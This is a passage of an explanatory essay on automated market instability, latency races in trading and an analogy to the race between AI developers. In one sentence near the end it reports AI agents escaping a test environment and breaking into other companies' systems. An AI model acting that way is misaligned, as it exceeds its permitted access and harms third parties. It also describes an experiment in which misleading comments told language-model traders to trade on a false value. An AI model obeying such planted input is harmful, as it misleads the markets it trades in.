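To turn a count of price jumps into a risk, one has to divide it by the number of occasions on which a jump could have happened. Nanex's events could be expressed as 14 a day for the whole market, which a regulator might want to know, or as one every two months for a large company's share, which might matter more to an investor. The rate per message would be tiny, since Golub and colleagues processed billions of trades and quotes to study 5,140 events. Nobody has counted how often rival programs were in a position to set off a cascade, which one would need to know to judge whether competition between machines is unstable.

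The way events are selected can distort a count even more than the choice of denominator. Famous cases make extreme price events seem much rarer and larger than they are. Laly and Petitjean collected 332 examples that Nanex published on its website from May 2011 to September 2014, which is fewer than one every two days, compared with the earlier count of 14 a day. This difference doesn't show that the events had almost stopped, because Henrichs and colleagues found 526 in just 100 shares in 2014, using Nanex's own time limit. The published examples were also unusually large. Those that Laly and Petitjean kept for analysis moved the price by an average of 10%, against about 1.5% in the complete search by Braun and colleagues.

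Many events also escape notice because they reverse quickly. A fall that lasts 400 milliseconds doesn't appear in a record of daily closing prices, so part of any apparent rise since the 1990s may come from more precise timestamps. Some researchers count only events that reverse. One study of Italian and Spanish shares, which Laly and Petitjean describe, required prices to recover at least 90% of the move within five minutes. Such a count can't show that crashes usually reverse, because it leaves out the ones that don't. Braun and colleagues set no such condition and found that fewer than 40% of events recovered completely within the next 100 trades, while about 30% regained less than a fifth of the move.

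There is no comparable count for markets run by people. Those markets could also fall and rebound without an obvious reason. On Monday 28 May 1962 the Dow Jones index fell 5.7%, and the next day it regained more than three quarters of the loss. People on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange made the trades, and the ticker that reported prices ran so late that many investors couldn't tell what their shares were worth. Traders who doubted the prices on their screens in 2010 were in a similar position.

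The 1962 episode proves that a sudden fall and recovery can happen without machines. Neither that episode nor counts based on Nanex's definition can show whether machines have made such events more common. People on a trading floor could hardly make ten successive trades in one share within 1.5 seconds, so a search of the 1962 records using that definition would find almost no events, however unstable the market was. A fair comparison would drop the time limit and count, for example, how many times per thousand trades a share had ten price changes in a row in one direction that added up to 0.8%.

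*Collective synchronization and high frequency systemic instabilities in financial markets* (Calcagnile, Bormetti and colleagues, 2015) offers the nearest thing to a before-and-after comparison, because it studied large price moves in American shares from 2001, over the years in which machines took over most trading. Braun and colleagues summarise the results for one-minute moves of more than four times the current volatility. The monthly number of these moves fell slightly up to 2013, but they increasingly happened in many shares at once. If automation caused that trend, it changed the kind of failure more than the frequency, and a simple count of events would not show the change.

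### What zero disasters can show

Nearly all of these events did little lasting harm, which invites the argument that competition between machines must be safe after so many trials. Statistics sets a limit on that argument. Suppose each trial has the same chance *p* of ending in disaster and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a disaster is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest *p* that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

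(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

After 100 trials without a disaster, the risk per trial could still be as high as about 3%, though it may be far lower or zero.

Dividing the same experience into smaller trials doesn't make it more reassuring. Suppose that automated markets had run for 20 years without a failure that nobody could repair. The exact bound on the risk of such a failure is then 14% a year. If we count days instead, there were about 5,040 trials, and the bound drops to 0.06% a day. Over a year of 252 trading days, that daily risk compounds to the same 14%. Counting billions of trades would give a tiny bound per trade but the same bound per year.

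The bound is also too optimistic if the trials aren't independent, and extreme price events come in clusters. The shares that Henrichs and colleagues studied had 492 of them on 28 January 2021, a third of the year's total. Those 492 events are weaker evidence than the same number on separate days would be, because a single cause may have produced most of them.

Even a correct bound applies only to trials of the same kind. Most of the small events seem to have come from an order too large for one exchange's book, and such a fall ends when the order does. A market can survive thousands of such falls without being tested for a cascade in which programs keep triggering one another. The record also measures the risk with backstops in place. These are outside rules or institutions that halt or reverse a failure, such as the exchange's pause in May 2010.

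Encounters that could end irreversibly will be far fewer than share trades. If the automatic defences of two hostile states had met 50 times without firing, the upper bound on the chance of firing would be about 6% per encounter. At that rate, the chance of at least one exchange of fire in the next ten encounters would be 46%. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million peaceful encounters, and share trades can't be counted among them.

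## Whether speed or similar strategies make automated markets unstable

People commonly blame crashes in automated markets on either speed or correlated strategies. Programs act within milliseconds, before a person can step in, and strategies are correlated when different traders respond to the same signal in the same direction at the same time. Counting price jumps can't separate these two explanations, which call for different remedies. Slowing trading does little if many programs are all trying to sell, and programs with more varied strategies may still act too fast for people to supervise.

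A market can have either feature without the other, which gives four combinations:

| Speed | Responses | Case | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Similar | Portfolio insurance, October 1987 | Shares fell 22.6% in a day |
| Slow | Similar | Quantitative share funds, August 2007 | Three days of heavy losses, then a rebound |
| Slow | Diverse | Simulated markets of mixed language models | Calm in some runs, bubbles in others |
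| Fast | Similar | Currency algorithms, 2003–2007 | No rise in volatility on average |
| Fast | Similar | Market makers when many French shares fell together | They joined the selling |
| Fast | Diverse | Market makers when a single share fell | They bought from the sellers |

Neither factor sorts these cases into calm and unstable ones. Slow markets crashed, and fast programs with correlated strategies left the currency market calm.

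### Similar strategies without speed

Portfolio insurance was a way of limiting losses by selling shares, or futures on a share index, as prices fell. In a simplified version, a fund worth $100 million sets a floor of $90 million and holds shares worth five times the amount it has above that floor. It starts with $50 million in shares and the rest in cash. If share prices fall by 10%, the fund loses $5 million and has only $5 million left above the floor. It can now hold only $25 million in shares, so it must sell $20 million of its remaining $45 million. This is a sensible precaution for one fund, but when many funds follow the same rule, their sales lower the price and they must all sell again.

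On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index fell 22.6%. A presidential task force led by Nicholas Brady attributed much of the selling to a handful of portfolio insurers and a few mutual fund groups. Computers worked out how much to sell, but people placed the orders and floor traders carried them out over a whole day. Investors who thought shares had become too cheap had hours to buy. Portfolio insurance can't fully explain the crash, though, because prices also fell steeply in countries where hardly anyone used it.

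In August 2007 the losses fell on a smaller group, hedge funds that used statistical models to pick some shares to buy and others to bet against. Several of the best known lost heavily within a few days, although the main American share index rose on the first two days. The finance researchers Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo had no access to the funds' records, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same type. Each day it bought shares that had lagged the market the day before and bet against those that had led it. With $8 of positions for every $1 of capital, the strategy lost about 5%, 11% and 11% on 7, 8 and 9 August, and gained about 24% on the 10th.

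Khandani and Lo proposed that one large fund had sold its holdings quickly, perhaps to raise cash. Its sales moved the prices of shares that similar funds also held, and those funds cut their positions to limit their losses, which moved the prices further. In the simulation, a fund that kept its positions through all four days lost about 7%, while one that sold everything on the third evening lost about 25%. They inferred this explanation from indirect evidence, but it fits both the sudden losses and the rebound. It also shows how a fund can be exposed to its rivals' decisions without trading with them or knowing what they hold.

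### Why similar errors do not cancel out

If a hundred traders misjudge a price independently, some will guess too high and others too low, and most of the error disappears from the average. Correlation weakens this effect. Suppose that each of *N* traders makes an error with variance σ², and that the errors of any two traders have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The variance of the average error is then

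(1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ²

The first part of the variance shrinks as more traders join. The second part doesn't depend on *N*, so adding traders can't bring the total below it. With ρ = 0.5 and a hundred traders, the total is 0.005σ² + 0.5σ² = 0.505σ², about the same as the 0.5σ² for the average error of two independent traders.

A group of *N* traders with an average correlation of ρ is equivalent to *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent traders, a number that can never exceed 1/ρ. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, cite a measurement in which ten language models that forecast events were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. This implies that their errors had an average correlation of about 0.68. A thousand models with the same correlation would be equivalent to about 1.5 independent forecasters.

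The same arithmetic applies to a market maker's risks. Suppose it buys equal amounts of fourteen shares that are all falling. If the falls are unrelated, its risk, measured as the variance of its average return, is a fourteenth of the risk on one share. If the falls have a correlation of 0.5, its risk is still more than half that of one share, and holding fourteen shares reduces risk no more than holding two unrelated ones would. A market maker therefore has good reason to treat a general fall differently from a fall in one share, even without knowing the cause.

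The formula concerns errors, though, and traders can also be alike in being right.

### When fast traders take the same side

Alain Chaboud and colleagues (2014), in *Rise of the Machines*, studied an electronic currency market whose records showed which orders came from computers. They tested whether the programs' strategies were correlated by measuring how often computers traded with each other. If computers place half of the orders and buy or sell independently of one another, about a quarter of all trades should have a computer on both sides. Computers traded with each other less often than this kind of calculation predicted, which suggests that many were trying to buy, or to sell, at the same time. Yet Chaboud and colleagues found no sign that this correlation made the market more volatile or otherwise worse on average.

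One reason may be that much of this trading corrected prices. Suppose a euro costs $1.50 and a dollar costs 100 yen, so a euro should cost 150 yen, but somebody offers 151. Programs that track the three prices can profit by selling euros for yen, and their sales push the price back to 150, where the profit disappears. Under portfolio insurance, by contrast, each sale lowers the price, which leads the funds to sell more. When many traders follow the same rule, they strengthen its effect, whether it corrects a price or drives it further down. An average over several years may also obscure a few minutes of instability, so the study is better evidence about normal trading than about crashes.

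Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues (2018) address that gap in *High frequency trading and extreme price movements*, which examines who traded during the extreme ten-second moves on Nasdaq described earlier. On average, high-frequency traders supplied liquidity during these moves, taking the other side when slower traders were mostly selling or mostly buying. They did so only when a single share moved, and took more liquidity than they supplied when several shares jumped together. Brogaard and colleagues found little evidence that these traders had caused the moves.

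The same switch occurs among designated market makers, firms that have promised an exchange they will keep trading in return for lower fees. *Do designated market makers provide liquidity during downward extreme price movements?* (Bellia, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) examined 148 sudden falls in French shares during 2013, which averaged 1.35% over nine and a half minutes. All of the designated market makers were high-frequency traders, and some belonged to investment banks.

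In the 121 falls that affected one share or only a few, the banks' market makers bought at every stage of the decline. In the other 27, when many shares fell together, specialist high-frequency firms sold in the middle stage and the banks' market makers sold in the last stage, while slower traders bought throughout. Prices also overshot more in these general falls, later regaining an average of 0.78 percentage points, compared with 0.33 after the isolated ones.

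The agreements gave market makers little reason to keep buying in a crash. Together, the banks' market makers lost an average of €2,800 in each isolated fall, while the exchange paid them about €25 for the liquidity they supplied. They could also meet their obligations without buying in a crash, because their offers to buy and sell had to be in place for 95% of the day but had to match the best price for only a small part of it. Bellia and colleagues think that the market makers took a general fall as a sign that the sellers knew something. They call the decision to sell rational, even though the combined selling temporarily pushed prices below what the shares were worth.

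The 27 cases of general falls all happened on two days, so they provide little more evidence than two independent events would. Fourteen were on 17 April, when the French government announced budget cuts after lowering its growth forecast, and thirteen were on 3 September, when there was no known news. The result is more credible because it agrees with that of Brogaard and colleagues, who used another country's data and a different way of finding extreme moves.

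Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019), in *High-Frequency Traders and Flash Events*, dispute the favourable half of Brogaard's finding. They argue that fixed ten-second windows combine a crash with its rebound. If a share falls from $50 to $49 in three seconds and recovers to $49.60 by the end of the window, the window records a fall of 0.8% instead of 2%, and anyone who bought during the rebound appears to have bought during the fall. They instead studied price moves lasting about a second and a half in 74 Nasdaq shares from 2008 and 2009. By one measure, the balance of buying and selling, high-frequency traders made these moves worse, and slower traders led the recovery.

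But in their regressions, which control for other influences, high-frequency traders on average took less liquidity than usual during extreme moves. They took less in large companies' shares and more in small companies' shares. The draft is marked preliminary and incomplete, and its data on who traded cover only Nasdaq, although the price moves often ran across several exchanges. The draft gives reason to doubt that fast traders reliably steady the price of a single share within a second or two, but it doesn't contradict the finding that they stop doing so when many shares move together.

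How similarly a group of programs trades can therefore change. The same market makers can buy from the sellers on one day and sell alongside them on another, depending on whether a signal reaches all of them at once. Bellia and colleagues also looked at periods when selling was as heavy as in the 148 falls but the price held up. Designated market makers often sold in those periods too, and the clearest difference was that slower traders bought much more.

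### Language models that read the same news

Firms could in principle reduce correlation by writing different programs, but that becomes harder if many of them rely on a few large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which companies train on much the same text. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026), including Andrew Lo, who studied the losses of August 2007, tested whether such models trade alike.

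Each model's trade can be split into two parts. The corrective part depends on the gap between the asset's true value and its price. If a share is worth $120 and costs $100, this part is an order to buy, and the order would be larger if the gap were wider. The remainder reflects all other influences, such as a recent trend or an analyst's opinion. If the remainders are correlated across models, they don't cancel out, as the variance formula shows.

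In the first experiment, seven models each responded to 64 scenarios that varied the gap, the recent trend, the volatility and the analysts' views. Ross and colleagues averaged five answers per scenario, removed the corrective part and compared the remainders for all 21 pairs of models. The remainders were more strongly correlated in pairs with higher average capability, measured by a general test of knowledge and reasoning or by a public ranking of chatbots. Depending on the measure, the regression explained 58% or 47% of the differences between pairs. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. The estimated floor was 0.010, compared with a variance of 0.021 for a single model, so ρ is near 0.5 and a hundred such models would be equivalent to about two independent ones.

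The correlation with capability has at least two possible explanations. Capable models may share mistakes, or they may answer less erratically. A weak model whose answers are partly random will correlate only weakly with other models, which would produce the same pattern even if capable models had no mistakes in common. Some of what the method leaves in the remainder is also reasonable, since a good trader might well respond to analysts' views. The floor is ρσ², so a rise in ρ increases it only if σ² doesn't shrink by a larger factor. The 21 pairs came from seven models, so they provide weaker statistical support than 21 independent observations would.

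The second experiment put the models into a simulated market for one asset. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds, and fell to 90 after two thirds. Each market contained copies of one model, traders who bought and sold at random, and a market maker. The price moved in proportion to the difference between buying and selling. For all three models, the price stayed closer to the true value as copies of the model replaced more of the random traders. When they had replaced all of them, the average error was 1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, the most aggressive model, and 2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most cautious. As with the currency programs, the market benefited when traders responded in the same way to sound information.

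Ross and colleagues then gave every model eight comments in every round. In one version the comments were generic and had no consistent direction, and the models still tracked the value well. In the other, all eight contained a misleading claim that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high and an instruction to trade on a lower estimate. A model that follows these comments will treat a displayed value of 120 as between 92 and 96, so if the price is 100, it will sell when it should buy. The misleading comments raised the average error in markets without random traders to between five and seven times that of a market with random traders alone. Every order moved the price towards the true value when the comments were generic, but when they were misleading the share fell to 68% for the Gemini model, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

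The experiment shows what happens when everyone believes the same false report, but not how often that would occur. The comments were unanimous and came with an instruction, whereas real commentary usually includes some disagreement. Random traders are also a weak comparison, because they read nothing and can't be misled. Human traders who read the same eight comments might have done as badly. Ross and colleagues ran each condition only three times. They also didn't vary the number of traders, so their market experiment doesn't test the prediction that the floor remains no matter how many traders join.

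The models in these simulations took turns in rounds, so speed played no part. The price stayed wrong rather than collapsing within seconds.

Mixing different models isn't a dependable cure, either. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, had groups of six language models forecast the price of an asset over 50 periods, copying an earlier experiment with people. The price depended on the average forecast:

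price = (average forecast for the next period + 3) / 1.05

Here 3 is the average dividend and 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%, so the asset is worth 3/0.05 = 60. If all six models forecast 60, the price is 60. Now suppose the price has just risen from 60 to 61, and all six expect it to keep rising by 1 in each of the next two periods. They forecast 63, and the price becomes 62.9. If they extend each new rise in the same way, the next two prices are 66.3 and 72.4. Similar forecasts can therefore inflate a bubble even without news or fast trading.

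Of 15 models, some settled on a price of 60 and others produced bubbles, defined as a price above 300 for at least three periods in a row. Results in markets that mixed the models varied greatly between runs. Bubbles sometimes formed even when only a minority of the models in the market produced them on their own. One cause was that advanced models that normally forecast 60 began to follow the trend when others did, because that earned them more. Programs that differ can therefore start to behave alike while they trade, and an inspector who checked only which company built each program would miss the change.

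Wang and Saxena come closest to testing speed and similarity together. They showed a fake headline to three language models from different companies, and all three sold their entire holding. The models did the same when shown a false press release from 2000 about the technology company Emulex. That release cut Emulex's market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes, years before high-frequency traders took over market making. Wang and Saxena then built a simulated market in which hundreds of agents made the decisions measured in the three models. With 400 agents, one fake headline crashed the market in every run, because each agent sold everything in a single order and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle.

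Without any deception, 400 agents using a model that sells as prices fall deepened a simulated crash of about the size of the one in 2010 from 9.2% to 17.3%. Both effects disappeared when the simulation included firm limits on losses and an automatic order freeze that took effect without waiting for the language model. The number 400 doesn't translate directly to a real exchange, where the result would depend on how much the agents held compared with the bids in the order book. The broker Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts traded by AI agents by September 2026, but that figure doesn't show how much money the agents control or how similar they are.

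Central banks have begun to warn about the same mechanism. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said on 16 November 2026 that traders who use a few models trained on overlapping data could react to news in similar ways, and a shared flaw or manipulated inputs could then disrupt markets more widely. According to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), he added that generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading. The Federal Reserve had just published a survey in which 87% of its contacts named AI as a notable risk to the financial system. The concerns listed in Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) were cyberattacks, complicated financing and a possible slump in AI earnings, so the 87% figure isn't evidence of herding.

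Ten days later, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the British financial system, gave a similar warning. It said that agents responding to similar information could amplify market swings even if each one worked as intended, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). It considered the use of agents in the most important financial functions limited so far. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 22% of responding financial firms had agents with conditional autonomy and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The Bank has also explored "kill switches" for trading, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026).

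Officials whose job is to anticipate trouble expressed these concerns. They report no case in which language models caused a crash, and their statements add authority to the simulations but no new evidence.

### How the two factors combine

In the earlier example of a feedback cascade, each cent of decline set off sales that lowered the price by a further *r* cents. The size of *r* depends largely on how similar the traders' strategies are. It is small when some traders sell after a fall and others buy, because their orders mostly offset one another, but it may exceed 1 when nearly all of them sell. Speed determines how many of these reactions take place before anybody can respond.

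Suppose that investors who would buy at a lower price need five minutes to check the news and place their orders. If *r* is 1.1 and the programs react once a minute, an initial fall of one cent has grown to about eight cents when the buyers arrive. If the programs react once a second, the fall would pass $33 within the first minute if the bids lasted that long. If *r* is 0.5, the total fall stays below two cents at either speed. Similar strategies make the programs push the price in the same direction, and faster reactions leave other investors less time to correct it.

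The five-second pause in the futures market in May 2010 fits this account because it interrupted the reactions without changing anybody's strategy. The automatic freeze in Wang and Saxena's simulation fits it too. But extra time helps only if somebody wants to buy, and in October 1987 too few investors did, even though they had a whole day.

Speed can also help, because a fast program can correct a price as quickly as another can distort it. The currency programs did this when they removed mismatches between exchange rates. The danger comes when sellers are fast and use similar strategies while buyers are slow, as in the general falls in French shares. But those falls, like the crash of 1987, differed from the currency market in many ways besides speed and similarity. The account therefore rests more on the arithmetic and the simulations than on comparisons of real markets in which only one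 of the two factors changed.

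## The race for faster trading and how far it resembles a race in AI

Trading firms pay for speed mainly to beat one another. In a latency race, they compete to be first, by fractions of a second, to act on the same public signal. In 2010 the company Spread Networks finished a cable between Chicago and New York that cost about $300 million and cut a message's round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. Within a few years the fastest traders had moved on to microwave towers, because signals travel faster through air than through glass fibre. Economists have modelled latency races and measured them unusually well, and people who build AI have begun to describe their own industry in similar terms.

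### How a public signal becomes a prize

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) traces the race to two features of ordinary exchanges, which accept orders at any moment and process them one at a time.

Suppose a market maker bids 50.00 for a share worth 50.05 and offers to sell it at 50.10. The price of index futures then jumps, and every firm's program calculates that the share is now worth 50.30. The offer at 50.10 is stale, meaning it reflects the old value, and whoever buys at that price gains 20 cents a share. The market maker tries to cancel the offer while its rivals send orders to buy, and only the first message to reach the front of the queue succeeds. If five equally fast firms take part, including the market maker, it has a one in five chance of cancelling in time. It expects to lose 16 cents a share, and each of its four rivals expects to gain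 4 cents, even though all five saw the same signal at the same time.

The market maker recovers this loss from investors by keeping its bid and offer further apart. Let *h* be half the gap between them, *J* the size of a jump in value, *n* the number of investors' trades between jumps and *N* the number of fast firms. Between one jump and the next, the market maker earns *nh* from investors, and it then loses *J* − *h* if a rival gets there first. Any fast firm can choose either role, so in equilibrium both roles earn the same:

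*nh* − (*J* − *h*)(*N* − 1)/*N* = (*J* − *h*)/*N*, so *nh* = *J* − *h*

If *J* is 25 cents and investors trade four times between jumps, *h* is 5 cents, which gives the gap of 10 cents in the example. The four investors pay 20 cents in total, which equals the prize. *N* no longer appears in the equation, so extra competitors divide the prize among more firms without making trading cheaper.

The prize gives each firm a reason to buy speed. Suppose that two firms compete for prizes worth $10 million a year and that a faster connection costs $3 million. Equally fast firms share the prizes, and a firm that is faster than its rival takes them all. The table gives A's profit first and B's second, in millions of dollars:

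| | B does not buy speed | B buys speed |
|---|---|---|
| A does not buy speed | 5, 5 | 0, 7 |
| A buys speed | 7, 0 | 2, 2 |

Whatever B does, A earns more by buying (7 instead of 5, or 2 instead of 0), and the same is true for B. Both therefore buy, and each earns 2 instead of the 5 it would have earned if neither had bought. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It lasts as long as the connection costs less than half the prize, and it returns whenever somebody sells a faster connection.

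Budish and colleagues tested the idea on arbitrage between E-mini futures and SPY, a fund that holds shares in the same 500 companies. Gaps between the two prices lasted a median of 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. The median profit stayed at about 0.08 index points, or $4 per futures contract, and the number of opportunities rose and fell with market volatility. Competition had shortened the time available to take the profit without reducing the profit, which the slides *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate* describe as looking like a "constant".

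### What the failed messages showed

That one trade was worth about $75 million a year, but nobody could tell what all such trades were worth in total, because an exchange's usual records contain only the orders that succeeded. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) overcame this problem in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* with the help of the FCA, which used its legal powers to obtain every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange over nine weeks in 2015. The 43 usable days contained about 2.2 billion messages concerning the shares of 350 large companies, including failed attempts to trade or cancel orders.

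"Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'" counts a race when at least two participants tried to trade or cancel orders in the same share at the same price at almost the same moment, at least one of them was trying to trade, and some succeeded while others failed. The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the loser's message reached the exchange first, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers reversed the order.

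Races made up about 22% of trading volume in these shares. Six firms accounted for 82% of the wins and 87% of the losses. They did about 80% of the trading against stale offers but had posted only about 42% of the offers taken, which means that much of this trading was by the fastest firms against slower ones.

The average race was worth only about £2. Spread over all trading outside the races, the profits came to 0.0053%, or about £5 on a trade of £100,000. Investors usually paid only about £30 to trade that amount, so Aquilina and colleagues calculate that ending the races would make liquidity 17% cheaper. They estimate that the races are worth about £60 million a year in Britain and $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

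The worldwide figure is the least certain, since it assumes that trading volume, volatility and race profits are related in other markets as they were in London in 2015. Other definitions of a race give between $2.3 billion and $8.4 billion. The same method gives $7 billion for the turbulent year 2020, but this is projected from the London data. The baseline also treats two trading desks of one firm as rivals. In about a fifth of races, the winner lost money when profits were measured a second later.

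Separate evidence comes from storms between Chicago and New York, where rain and snow weaken the microwave signals that give the fastest firms their advantage. The economists Andriy Shkilko and Konstantin Sokolov (2020) found that trading costs fell when storms took away this advantage, as we would expect if market makers charge investors for the risk of losing races.

### The case for fast trading

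The head of an American lobby group for high-frequency traders said widespread latency arbitrage, or profiting from stale offers, was a myth. Aquilina and colleagues disagree, but they accept that the cost of the practice is too small to matter to a household saving for retirement, and that trading became much cheaper as computers replaced people. Most of that fall in cost came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms competed over millionths of a second, so it is a much better argument for automation than for the latency race.

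A better defence is that market makers need speed to cancel stale offers. When the Stockholm exchange sold a faster connection to its computers, the finance researcher Jonathan Brogaard and colleagues found that the buyers were mainly market makers and that liquidity improved. This is compatible with the model, because a market maker that becomes faster than its rivals loses less often and can offer a narrower gap, but the benefit shrinks once rivals buy the same connection.

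Fast traders also correct prices sooner. This is useful when a price would otherwise stay wrong for an hour, but when the correction comes only 10 millionths of a second earlier, it is hard to see who benefits apart from the firm that made it.

### Changing the rule for everyone

A trading firm that slows down loses the race without ending it, but an exchange can end the race by changing how it handles orders. Budish and colleagues propose frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then matches them all at a single price.

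A firm that is 10 microseconds faster than its rivals then gains from its speed only if the news arrives in the last 10 microseconds of the interval, which happens one time in 10,000. Otherwise, the market maker has time to cancel its stale offer. If it fails to cancel, several firms bid for the offer in the same auction, competing on price instead of speed until the price approaches 50.30. In a letter to the CFTC, Budish, Cramton and Shim add that the deeper order books they expect would probably make mini flash crashes less likely. This is a prediction from the model, and the evidence on whether speed causes crashes is mixed.

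The other remedy is a speed bump, a short delay on incoming orders. If orders that would trade at once must wait 3 milliseconds while cancellations go straight through, a market maker can withdraw a stale offer even when its equipment is slightly slower than a rival's. The American exchange IEX, which regulators approved in 2016, delays all incoming orders by 350 microseconds and uses that time to update standing orders whose prices follow other exchanges. It has attracted a few percent of American share trading.

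A delay on one exchange can also shift costs to the rest of the market. In 2015 the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha imposed a random delay of 1 to 3 milliseconds on most orders that would trade immediately. The finance researcher Haoming Chen and colleagues found that market makers on Alpha gained but trading costs across the Canadian market rose. When an investor bought on several exchanges at the same time, Alpha's market makers could see the purchases elsewhere and cancel their offers before the delayed part of the order arrived.

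Regulators have reached different decisions about such delays. The CFTC let a futures exchange delay some gold and silver orders by 3 milliseconds in 2019, while the SEC rejected a 4-millisecond delay on the share exchange Cboe EDGA in 2020 because the delay would have treated some traders worse than others.

Batch auctions have not been cleanly tested. Europe's periodic auctions run alongside continuous trading and take nearly all their prices from it, so stale offers in the main order books remain exposed to faster traders. Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders every few seconds for years, but it switched to continuous trading in 2020, partly to match practice abroad. Exchanges may have little interest in ending the race. In a talk summarised by the technology investor a16z crypto, Budish argues that exchanges earn their money by selling data and speed, not from trading fees.

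### What AI developers gain by being first

AI company employees described a similar trap in "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026. They warned that automated AI research could outrun people's ability to control the results. More than 1,200 had signed by the next day, including some senior executives, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The statement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, describes intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. An Axios headline called this a prisoner's dilemma (*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

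The payoffs differ, though. In a latency race only rank counts, so if every firm becomes a millisecond faster, none earns more than before. AI developers are paid partly for rank, since some customers want only the best model, and partly for how capable their models are, since the second-best model can still write software or answer questions.

Suppose that A and B in the earlier table are AI developers and that a more capable model costs 3, as the faster connection did. Suppose also that the model earns its developer 4 regardless of how it ranks against the other firm's. If both firms advance, each gets 6, which is more than the 5 each gets if both hold back, so there is no dilemma. The race benefits both firms and probably their customers.

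Now suppose that each advance also carries a risk of accidents or attacks, and that this risk costs each firm 2 on average, whichever of them made the advance. The payoffs become:

| | B holds back | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 5, 5 | −2, 9 |
| A advances | 9, −2 | 2, 2 |

Advancing is again the better choice whatever the rival does, and both end up worse off. But here the dilemma depends on the size of the risk. If the shared cost were 0.4 instead of 2, each firm would get 5.2 when both advanced, and a common limit would leave both worse off. The case against the latency race rests on waste that Aquilina and colleagues could measure, while the case for slowing AI rests mostly on accidents that have not happened yet. People who disagree about how likely those accidents are will also disagree about whether there is a dilemma.

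The size of the prize in AI can also change, because a company can use its newest model to build the next one, so a small lead may grow. In trading, a firm that wins a latency race at 10:01 has no head start at 10:02 beyond the equipment it already owned. The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) that the evaluation organisation METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. If such leads grow, rank matters more than sales of today's models suggest, and the pressure to be first is stronger than in trading. Rank may matter even more between states, because military advantage is always relative to a rival.

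Progress in AI also benefits people outside the race, so slowing it down could do more harm than slowing down trading. Investors would lose almost nothing if all traders became a millisecond slower, but patients might wait longer for a medicine that AI could help discover. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives such benefits as one reason for opposing a pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also describes a "race to the top" in which companies copy one another's safety practices, partly because job candidates prefer employers that have them. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects that a company trying to lead on safety by staying ahead in capability pushes its rivals to compete on both. The race to the top has no obvious counterpart in trading, since copying a rival's faster cable doesn't make markets safer.

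Speed competes with safety more directly in AI than in trading. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei said that the delay had let the company move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. The count doesn't measure how serious the problems were, but it does show that the delay allowed safety work that would otherwise have happened later or not at all. Some of the danger also comes from AI systems that act against instructions. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two other companies' systems, after which it paused training. One reason to slow down is to gain time to make AI systems follow instructions, which is barely a problem with a trading program that cancels stale offers.

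### Proposals for a common speed limit

"Pacing the Frontier" asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a slowdown possible, but did not ask for an immediate one. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He noted that some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support. Agreements among rivals to hold back products are suspect under competition law for good reason, since in most markets the rivals gain and their customers lose.

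State lawmakers behind three AI safety laws took the same side that month. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called coordinated pacing probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. The leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but there were still no new laws by early December, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

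Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, outlines a law with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on pace. One limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next. This is the closest counterpart to a batch auction, because it would bind all the leading companies and stop them from immediately using each lead to gain another. But a batch auction makes a small lead nearly worthless, whereas the wait would only reduce how fast a lead can grow. If company A completes a model on 1 March and company B on 1 April, and both wait 60 days, A is still a month ahead.

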